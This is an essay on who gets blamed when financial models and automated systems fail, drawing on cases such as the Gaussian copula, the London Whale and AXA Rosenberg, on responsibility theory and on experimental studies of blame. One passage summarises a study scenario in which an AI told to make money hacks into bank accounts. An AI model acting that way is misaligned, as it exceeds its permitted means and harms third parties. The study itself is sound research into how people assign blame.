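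A monthly price-comparison service called Totem added to the pressure. It sent banks imaginary CDOs to price and showed them how their prices compared with other banks'. A bank whose prices were too far from the average did not receive the comparison. Even the J.P. Morgan team that developed the standard version of the formula did not use it for the bank's own valuations until a year later, when everyone else was already using it. One quant concluded that if he invented a much better model, he would lose money on it for years because the rest of the market would keep setting prices with the old one.

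### The rating agencies

The investment banks' own use of the formula did not cause the catastrophic losses. MacKenzie and Spears estimated that it took a loss of roughly $20 billion to $50 billion to destroy a global bank, and no single bank ever lost that much on CDOs of corporate debt. The catastrophic losses came from CDOs made from mortgage-backed securities, which were tranches of pools of home loans. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

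Buyers of these CDOs mostly left the analysis to the rating agencies. At each agency, one group rated the mortgage securities and another then rated the CDO that contained them. The second group treated mortgage securities much like corporate bonds. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of mortgage, the figure it also used for companies in one industry.

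Vasicek's formula suggests why this correlation was too low. In a large pool of mortgages, the luck of individual borrowers averages out, so losses depend only on the state of the economy. Middle tranches of two similar pools should then fail in almost the same conditions, so their correlation should be close to 1.

The default rate was another bad input. The agencies estimated it from historical records, which for subprime mortgages covered only a period of rising house prices and one mild recession. If each loan in the earlier example has a 10 percent chance of defaulting instead of 2 percent, and the correlation stays at 0.3, the chance that more than 20 percent default rises from 0.7 percent to 15 percent. No copula could have corrected a wrong default rate, because the user supplies it.

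Bankers knew how the agencies' models worked because they could download them. Two interviewees described using optimization programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a large AAA tranche. The highest-yielding securities tend to be the riskiest. Demand from CDOs also displaced the traditional buyers of middle tranches, who had examined the mortgages carefully. Market participants' trust in the low correlation helped produce many loans that defaulted together.

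MacKenzie and Spears called it "quite wrong" to focus on Li, and the dates support them. Standard & Poor's moved to a copula of Li's type only in December 2005, and the agency Fitch kept a single-period model. The agencies' versions were closer to Vasicek's work and a 1997 J.P. Morgan system than to Li's paper. The agencies also relied largely on default records and their own judgement, so Salmon was wrong to blame the bad numbers on Li's use of prices from the market for default insurance.

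Li had little influence over how others used his idea. The rating agencies chose the assumptions that went into the formula, so in that sense they were designers too, and they deserve much more of the blame than Li does. So do the bankers who exploited those assumptions.

### Villains or scapegoats?

In *Financial Models and Society: Villains or Scapegoats?* (2018), the sociologist Ekaterina Svetlova presented case studies of investors which suggested that models do not dictate decisions. If so, blaming a formula hides the choices of the people who used it.

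The case of the copula only partly supports her argument. As she would expect, quants and traders recognised the formula's flaws. But accountants, risk managers and competitors had all made it hard to use anything else, so the formula shaped what banks did whether or not anyone believed in it.

MacKenzie and Spears first circulated their argument in 2012, and Salmon and Cathy O'Neil published replies. O'Neil agreed on her blog, mathbabe, that the quants had not been fooled, and thought this would surprise nobody in the industry. She said managers cared little about a quant's doubts as long as the profits looked good, and understood the models well enough to see how to game them. She did not excuse the quants, few of whom had objected in public, "partly because they were paid really well not to". A reader who signed as Bobito went further, arguing that quants, like engineers who design propulsion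 systems for arms manufacturers, know what their employer does and share responsibility for it.

Bobito's comparison is fair to quants who helped game the ratings, but it is harder to apply to Li or Vasicek, who published or shared methods that other firms misused years later.

Banks kept using the formula despite the attack on it. They repaired the standard version by assuming that lenders recover less from defaulters when the economy is bad. In 2011 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, looked at how banks model operational risks such as fraud and system failures. J. R. Varma noted in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well* that 83 percent of the banks that used copulas for this used the Gaussian one.

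### JPMorgan's London Whale

Official investigators can look inside one firm and find out who built a model, who approved it and who relied on it. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Rivals called one of the office's London traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because his bets were so large.

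In January 2012 the office's growing value-at-risk pushed the whole bank over its limit. At the end of that month the office switched to a new value-at-risk model, and its reported risk fell by about half. For the first quarter, the new model gave $67 million, while the old one would have given $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The bank did not mention the change when it announced its results in April.

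The analyst in the investment office who built the new model had never developed a value-at-risk model before, according to the bank's own January 2013 report. A separate model review group approved it. The reviewers did not compare its results with the old model's, because they assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. They knew that staff calculated the figures on spreadsheets, and the reviewers considered this process "error prone", CFO magazine reported. Some figures that staff were supposed to update by hand were out of date, according to PFI's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*.

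One spreadsheet measured how much a default rate had changed by mistakenly dividing the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, the difference is 1 point and the average is 2.5, so the correct change is 40 percent. Dividing by the sum, 5, gives 20 percent. The mistake halved every result, so the market looked calmer than it was.

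The spreadsheet attracted much of the press attention, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treated it as a lesson in the dangers of Excel. The spreadsheet was defective, but the bank could not establish how much the defect had lowered the total. The low total removed a warning while the traders increased their positions, but it did not cause losses by itself.

The bank put most of the blame on the investment office. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" as "poor". The fuller 2013 report criticised the traders, their managers, weak risk limits and the approval of the model, though it acknowledged that the model's reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly.

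In March 2013 a Senate subcommittee published a harsher account. It accused the bank of using the new model to escape a limit, hiding losses, and misleading investors and its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It also criticised the OCC for missing the problem. The witnesses listed in *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013) include Ina Drew, who had run the investment office, and its former head of market risk, but not the analyst.

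The two reports agree on most of the facts about the model and differ mainly about motive. The analyst started work on the model in 2011, before the bank exceeded its limit, so escaping the limit can't have been the original reason for building it, though it is a plausible reason for the rush to approve it. The bank also had an interest in calling the episode a series of mistakes.

JPMorgan paid about $1 billion to American and British regulators and admitted to the SEC that it had broken securities laws. The bank halved its chief executive's pay for 2012 and recovered money from several managers and traders. American prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues with hiding losses but dropped the cases in 2017. Nobody charged the analyst. By 2013 the bank had used at least four value-at-risk models for these derivatives since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches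 Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*.

### AXA Rosenberg and Transamerica

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment firm, picked shares with a model that its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, had developed. An optimizer combined forecasts of each share's return with estimates of its risk. In 2007 programmers at the group's research centre connected a new risk model to the optimizer. The risk model supplied some figures as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. A 5 percent risk written as 0.05 is a hundred times too small when the other figures are percentages. The optimizer therefore gave too little weight to risks that affect many shares at once.

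According to the SEC's order of February 2011, an employee found the error in June 2009 and reported it. Rosenberg told colleagues to keep quiet and not to correct it immediately. When clients complained about poor returns, the firm blamed market volatility. The firm told the SEC about the error in March 2010, after learning that examiners were about to visit, and told its clients in April. The error affected 608 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million.

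The firm repaid that money and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. He comes closest in these cases to a designer whom regulators punished, though the SEC sanctioned him for the cover-up. It did not charge the programmers, but it faulted the firm for lacking procedures to check that its model worked. An SEC official also warned that investment firms often keep models away from their compliance staff to protect trade secrets.

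In the Transamerica case, which the SEC settled in August 2018, the models had no meaningful formal approval. Aegon USA Investment Management, a sister company of the fund manager Transamerica Asset Management, had one inexperienced junior analyst build its models. The companies then sold funds and other products to the public based on those models without first confirming that they worked. After discovering numerous errors in the models, the companies stopped using them but did not tell investors that they had stopped or why.

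Four companies in the group agreed to pay $97.6 million, which went to investors. The SEC also penalised two of the analyst's superiors, a former chief investment officer who paid $65,000 and a former director who paid $25,000. It treated the analyst's inexperience as evidence against the people who had given him the work, even though he was the sole designer and would have been easy to blame.

In all three cases, the authorities mainly sanctioned firms and managers for failing to check a model or for misleading people about it, and penalised nobody simply for building a bad one.

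### Model-risk guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervise American banks, had tried to prevent such failures before JPMorgan's loss by issuing guidance called SR 11-7 in April 2011. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have each one validated by people who hadn't built it and didn't stand to gain from its approval. Validators were to examine the model's theory, data and code, and compare its outputs with real events. The agencies made senior managers and directors responsible for this process.

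The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to report them, and the standing to get them fixed.

JPMorgan's reviewers worked in a separate group, but they did not use that independence when they examined the new model, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared. Some risk managers in the investment office told the bank's investigators that they had not felt independent enough to challenge the office's practices, according to CFO. An organisation can follow the guidance and still approve a bad model if the traders have more influence than the reviewers.

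On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. They also withdrew guidance on credit-scoring models from 1997 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation and effective challenge, but leaves banks much more freedom:

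- The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- Banks can match the effort they put into validation to the importance of the model.
- If there is an urgent business need, a bank can use a model before validating it, provided it takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use.
- Failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

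The exception for urgent needs makes sense in an emergency, but JPMorgan's traders also thought their need was urgent. Under the new text, roles should be clear and accountability well defined, but directors are no longer singled out.

The definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's faulty division was simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet, but it probably would not have been exempt because it was part of a larger statistical model. A bank could still easily misjudge which calculations are excluded. The definition also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, as Knight's router did.

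The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a bank that scores loan applicants with a conventional machine-learning model should consult it. A bank that has an AI agent handle the applications has to decide for itself what controls are appropriate. The exclusion avoids applying old tests to systems they may not suit, but it means banks get the least specific advice about the newest systems. The agencies planned to ask for public comments on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026).

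Within a bank, this guidance spreads responsibility beyond the modeller. Developers answer for the assumptions, validators for the checks, and managers for how they use the results. A reviewer with enough authority could have made JPMorgan compare its two models, which would have exposed the sudden fall in reported risk. But the guidance applies only to banks, so it did not cover investment firms like AXA Rosenberg or Transamerica's managers.

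It also offers little protection against many banks making the same mistake. The agencies ask each bank to consider its "aggregate risk", including models that share data or assumptions, but a bank can do this only for its own models. The Gaussian copula was dangerous largely because everyone used it, and LTCM's risk model likewise did not account for how many other firms held the same trades. Validation could even make banks more alike, because the agencies suggest comparing a model with others as one way to check it. A bank that compared its CDO model with the market standard in 2006 would have been reassured to find that the two agreed, as the users of Totem were every month.

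Supervisors are in a better position to compare banks. In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which large banks had calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. The committee was concerned that the answers varied too much, which is reasonable if some banks are understating their risks to hold less capital. But a supervisor looking for another flawed model shared by many banks, like the Gaussian copula, would also have to worry about answers that agree too closely.

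## Why do people look for a human behind the machine?

In the finance cases, people usually stopped blaming the machine once they could name somebody, but they did not all name the same party. Commentators on the flash crash first imagined a clumsy trader, many people retelling Knight's loss blamed one technician, and regulators mostly charged firms. People look for a human partly because they tend to blame whoever seems to have been free to act otherwise. Another reason is that courts can hold only a person or an organisation liable, but neither reason reliably leads people to blame the designer.

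### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion, rather than blame whoever is in charge or the whole group.

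The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that outsiders could hardly see what any one of them had done wrong. Nissenbaum thought that blame would either be divided among too many people to matter or fall on the computer itself, which people were too ready to blame.

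Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody deserves the blame. Traditionally, people blame the operator if a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. In both cases, people assume that whoever they blame had control over what happened.

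A machine that keeps learning after it is sold weakens that control. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It learned by trial and error, so some errors were unavoidable and did not mean that anyone had built it badly. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

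*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies persuasively that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can foresee that it might make a mistake, though not which one, and is free not to activate it. This justifies blaming deployers for taking a risk. Matthias had similarly conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without a proper warning. But a deployer who takes a reasonable risk and is unlucky has done nothing wrong, so part of the responsibility gap remains.

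Matthias wrote about whom people ought to blame, whereas *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), describes whom they do blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and started again whenever a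 pilot began to correct the mistake.

Elish acknowledged that operators do not always take the blame. The New York Times used the words "Computer Mistake" in a headline about the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The machine's operators could not tell that it was malfunctioning unless patients reported pain, and the press heard of the accidents only after months of inquiries. She expected crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and selected press coverage, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

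The retellings of Knight's loss that focus on the technician fit Elish's idea well, but the SEC's case against the firm does not. None of the three ideas predicts that blame will end up on designers. Of the rules discussed here, the old one about exploding candles comes closest, but it applies only when the machine has a defect.

### How people divide the blame in experiments

Awad, Levine and colleagues asked 786 Americans about a car with two drivers in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). The main driver steered, and the second driver was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for a pedestrian's death and how much each had caused it, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

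In one story, the main driver was safely on course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. The driver at fault scored between 81 and 87, whether human or machine. In the other story, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault:

| Main driver and second driver | Main driver's rating | Second driver's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
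| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

This result only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Machines received blame scores 10 to 15 points lower when driving with a human than with another machine, so the human's presence did protect them. But humans scored about the same whoever they were driving with, so the blame that machines avoided did not shift to the humans.

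A second experiment with 779 people also found that machines received less blame when both drivers were at fault. In a third, with 973 people, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and participants blamed humans and machines about equally. Some participants rated the car and others rated its manufacturer or programmer, and the ratings were similar. Awad and colleagues suggested that people who blame a car may be thinking of its makers. If so, a newspaper that first blames an algorithm and later blames its designers may not have changed its view much.

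Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, found a related effect in four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read that a two-member team at a bank had mishandled loan applications, without learning which member was at fault. They divided responsibility between the two on a 100-point scale, and gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a human colleague. The standardised effects, which measure the difference relative to the spread of the answers, ranged from small (0.24) to fairly large (0.71).

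Some participants imagined themselves as the human, and they still took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague. In the first study they took 48 of 100 points with an AI and 41 with a colleague, so they put slightly more than half on the AI. Participants in the second study thought the AI had less freedom to act than a person, and this belief statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference. The researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

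People can blame the AI more than the human when the AI clearly chose to do harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average of 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45, a standardised effect of 0.66. In a follow-up with about 50 people for each version, those who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the AI 47 and the user 87. In a third experiment, a human who decided to hack the accounts after an AI asked for money scored 94, whereas an AI that made the same decision had scored 74.

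These results are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues if people blame whoever seems to have had a choice, and assume that humans have more choice than machines. Other research is harder to reconcile with these findings. In their review, Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, a health care study that found little difference, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a company for the same decision.

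Researchers disagree about whether people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. On average they gave the programmer 40 percent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more and the company less.

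Joo then tried to create that impression. In an experiment with 101 people, some read about an AI called Tony who could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. They assigned Tony 10 percent of the responsibility and the company 23 percent, while those who read about a nameless AI assigned it 6 percent and the company 29 percent. Both effects were modest, with effect sizes of about 0.35, and were statistically significant only because Joo used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In another experiment, 163 people rated each party separately, so the shares did not have to add up to 100. Those who read about a humanlike AI blamed it more but did not blame the company any less. The apparent scapegoating may therefore come from forcing people to divide a fixed total.

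Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found almost no relationship between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it. The correlations among their 199 participants were 0.12 and 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. But participants rated the minds of the AI systems people used every day, not the ones in the study's stories. Two-thirds gave these systems the lowest possible score for feeling pain and pleasure, which left little variation. The result is therefore weak evidence against Joo's.

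Joo's first study is good evidence that people look past a machine to its designers, at least when a questionnaire lists the programmer as an option. Carro and Lagnado found something similar when they added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests. Participants judged the developer harshly and the user less so, while the AI's ratings barely changed. But the developer in that story had plainly done something wrong. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone while an AI system limited their choice of actions to six, four, two or one. They held the system's developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six.

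### Courts, investigators and organisations

Under American law, an AI system is not a legal person, so a court can't order it to compensate anyone, and somebody else has to answer for the harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested how this rule affects the way people assign blame. Their participants acted as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping with a cloned voice, and 36 percent assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally bear any fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

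Three participants gave the same first answer but revised it differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One shifted blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user rather than to the company that deployed it. That figure falls to 27 percent when people who merely raised every share in proportion are excluded. The study had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some people may just have changed their minds. Even so, when people look for a human behind the machine, they can end up blaming the person it harmed, which reduces that person's compensation.

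Courts already have a way to avoid this when the wrongdoer is an employee. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64 percent total passed the 60 percent threshold at which the employer could have to pay the whole award. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a similar route for AI, using the example of a Cruise robotaxi that misread a collision with a pedestrian in October 2023. Nobody was in the driver's seat, and the paper treats the software as a conduit through which the company's design choices caused harm.

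Some rules make a particular person responsible before any accident happens. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Regulators also count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish pointed out that if the autopilot meets this standard and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only remaining part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

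Investigators also know the outcome before they begin. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975) that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and mostly don't notice its influence on them. Outcomes also affect how experts judge the quality of care. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists case histories that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The proportion of "appropriate care" ratings was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Investigators are likely to judge a technician's slip more harshly after a loss as large as Knight's than if the same slip had done little damage.

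An investigation's method also affects its findings. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared eight manuals for accident investigators in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight described accidents as several causes combining in a sequence that ends in harm. Investigators who follow such a manual will tend to find the kinds of causes it lists and recommend fixing those. They could easily miss a feedback loop, which has no obvious first step. The study examined only manuals, so it can't show how often experienced investigators depart from them.

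In 1974 the accident investigator Jerome Lederer objected to the category "pilot error" because it did not explain why an accident had happened. He preferred categories such as pilot error "induced by design of aircraft", which would lead investigators to examine the aircraft's design as well as the pilot's actions. A similar difference in what they examined may help explain why government auditors and a sociologist gave such different accounts of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), though both could be right.

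Organisations have their own reasons to blame someone or something else. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood described three ways officials avoid blame. They can argue about what happened, give others the responsibility, or choose procedures that leave them less exposed to blame. A fixed rule or a computer program helps with the last, because an official who follows it can deny having made a choice.

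In December 2020, Stanford's medical centre offered its first COVID-19 vaccines to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom were treating patients with the disease. Joo recounts that the centre's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". The algorithm was a fairly simple scoring formula, written by people at Stanford and based on factors such as age and job.

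An organisation can also use a human to protect a machine from blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is employed to check a medical chatbot's advice and takes the blame for failing to catch a dangerous recommendation. Knight's chief executive blamed both the technology and his staff on the same day. Hood's theory explains why managers might blame either, but it is less helpful for predicting which they will choose.

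### From experiments to real inquiries

The experiments are a better guide to how newspaper readers and jurors assign blame than to how professional investigators do. Participants usually read a paragraph stating what each party did, which an inquiry may need months to establish. They are mostly online volunteers from a few English-speaking countries, and they lose nothing by answering wrongly. They answer within minutes, so the experiments can't show how blame shifts over several years. The accidents usually involve one machine and a few people, and none involves thousands of traders and programs, as the flash crash did.

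Professional investigators can look further for causes than the public does. After a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, the press spread a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and colleagues saw this as a real case of the pattern in their experiments. The NTSB faulted the Tesla driver for inattention and the truck driver for failing to give way, but it also found that the Tesla's design had allowed its driver to stop paying attention for long periods.

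An institution's purpose affects what it concludes about a disaster, as the response to a death in Tempe, Arizona, shows. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road. Within days, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the car's safety driver might face charges. The NTSB later found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, so she was more than a scapegoat. But Uber's software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and the company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors, who had to decide whom they could convict of a crime, found no basis for charging Uber. In 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years'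 probation.

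## Which failures come from optimization itself rather than from a defect?

The investigators of the Tempe crash had several faults to weigh, but some disasters involve no faulty part. We can tell the two kinds apart by asking whether the harm would still have occurred if every part had met its specification.

The flash crash probably came from optimization itself, while faulty code caused the losses at Knight Capital and AXA Rosenberg. JPMorgan's London Whale loss is a mixed case. Correct arithmetic in the spreadsheet would have raised the reported risk, but the traders could still have made the same bets.

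The test is easy to rig, because an investigator can blame any disaster on a defect by adding a requirement to the specification afterwards, such as that a trading program "never contribute to a crash." The specification therefore has to be what the makers intended before the accident, and it has to describe the program rather than the whole market.

A yes doesn't prove that optimization was responsible, either. If engineers plan and build a flood wall three metres high and the river rises four metres, every part has met its specification, but no optimization was involved. It also helps to ask whether the harm would have been much smaller if the same parts had worked alone or had searched less hard for a high score. The ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 would have done much less harm under those conditions. The agencies' assumptions were already wrong, but they became far more dangerous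 once bankers used optimization programs to exploit them.

### Risk from inside the market

The economists Jón Daníelsson and Hyun Song Shin described failures of this kind in a 2002 paper, *Endogenous Risk*. Endogenous risk comes from the way people react to events and to one another. Exogenous risk comes from outside, like bad weather for a farmer, whose precautions don't make rain more likely.

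Their example was London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed alarmingly when it opened in June 2000. When the bridge moved slightly sideways, walkers adjusted their steps to keep their balance. Those steps pushed the bridge further, so more people had to adjust. In later tests, one span stayed steady until about 160 people were walking on it, then began to sway.

Borrowed money can create a similar threshold. Suppose a fund has assets of 2,500 and capital of 100, so its leverage is 25, and its managers want to keep it there. If the assets lose 1, the capital falls to 99, which supports assets of only 25 × 99 = 2,475. The fund still has 2,499, so it must sell 24. Suppose also that each unit sold lowers prices enough to cost every fund with the same holdings 0.02. Selling 24 then costs the fund another 0.48, which forces it to sell again, and so on:

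1 + 0.48 + 0.48² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.48) = 1.9

If two such funds each lose 1, each suffers from the other's sales as well as its own. Every round of losses is then 0.96 times the last, and the total is 25 times the first loss, or a quarter of each fund's capital. With three funds, every round is 1.44 times the last, so the losses have no limit until the funds run out of capital. For *n* funds with leverage *L*, and a cost of *c* to each fund per unit sold, the multiplier is

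1 / (1 − *n*(*L* − 1)*c*)

as long as *n*(*L* − 1)*c* is less than 1. With *c* at 0.02, it gives these figures:

| Number of funds | Leverage of 10 | Leverage of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 3 | 2.2 | No limit |

Suppose two funds each have leverage of 25, and only one suffers the first loss of 1. Their combined loss is still 25, of which that fund loses 13 and the other loses 12. The second fund only kept its own leverage steady, but by the but-for test it caused most of the first fund's loss.

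Real managers have more choice than this. LTCM did not hold its leverage constant in August 1998, when its capital shrank much faster than its assets. Low prices also attract buyers, whom the formula leaves out, and the cost of selling usually rises as buyers disappear. But the arithmetic explains why a careful manager can find nothing wrong with a fund. The manager can calculate a reassuring 1.9 from the fund's leverage and the estimated cost of selling, but can't see how many other funds hold the same assets. MacKenzie's superportfolio posed this problem, and the volume loop in the flash crash has the same mathematical form.

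### 1987, 2007 and 2014

The finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein developed portfolio insurance to limit investors' losses. A program sold index futures as share prices fell and bought them back as prices rose. This works for one investor as long as others are willing to buy. By October 1987 the strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Prices fell about 10 percent between Wednesday 14 October and that Friday. Under their formulas, portfolio insurers should have sold about $12 billion in futures by Friday's close, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that more sales were coming and sell first. On Monday 19 October the Dow fell 22.6 percent, its largest one-day percentage loss ever.

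A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady blamed mechanical selling, regardless of price, by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. It also faulted poor coordination between the stock and futures markets. It accused nobody of wrongdoing, though blaming the strategy came close to blaming its designers. The economist Richard Roll weakened this account by showing that all 23 national stock markets he studied fell that month, including those of countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. The strategy may explain the speed of the American crash better than it explains why prices fell.

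Many funds that picked shares with statistical models lost heavily from 7 to 9 August 2007, although American share indices rose on the first two of those days. These funds sold as much short as they bought, so that general market movements would cancel out. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo did not have the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which each day bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold the best ones short. It lost 6.85 percent in three days and gained 5.92 percent on the fourth. With leverage they considered typical, the three-day loss would have exceeded a quarter of the fund's capital.

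Khandani and Lo suggested that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had sold a similar portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. The sale hurt everyone else who held the same shares, and some of them sold too. This was a hypothesis, and nobody has publicly identified the first seller. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, attributed the losses to extraordinary bad luck when he said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, even one such move would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe. A better explanation is that the bank's model had left out the other funds.

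Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back again. Min and Borch write that prices soared and then fell back "with no apparent reason". Five government bodies examined the trading records and reported in July 2015 that they could find no single cause. They found that traders had offered to buy and sell less as trading surged, but they named no culprit and asked for better data. Brokers had to start reporting their Treasury trades in 2017.

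Blame for the designers did not grow over time in any of these episodes. It was clearest in 1987, when the strategy had a name and known inventors. In 2014, prices recovered within minutes and no large firm failed, so few people had much reason to look for someone to blame.

### Normal accidents and sensible safeguards

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He attributed normal accidents to complex interaction, in which events follow sequences that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling, in which the output of one part becomes the input of another with little slack. These accidents can happen without anyone making a mistake. Perrow also argued that safety devices often increase the danger, because they add new interactions and make people overconfident. He concluded that the case for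 closing all American nuclear plants seemed clear.

Min and Borch find both properties in automated markets. American shares trade on 13 exchanges and more than 40 other venues, and the fastest programs respond to changes in the order book within millionths of a second. They cite a count of about fourteen small flash crashes on an average trading day.

Researchers did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm that trades with machine-learning models. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables connecting the firm to its programs, which ran beside an exchange's computers in Illinois. The programs could still trade, but staff could no longer watch them at full speed. The staff assessed the danger, decided that a slower backup was not good enough, and within half an hour used a kill switch to withdraw from the market.

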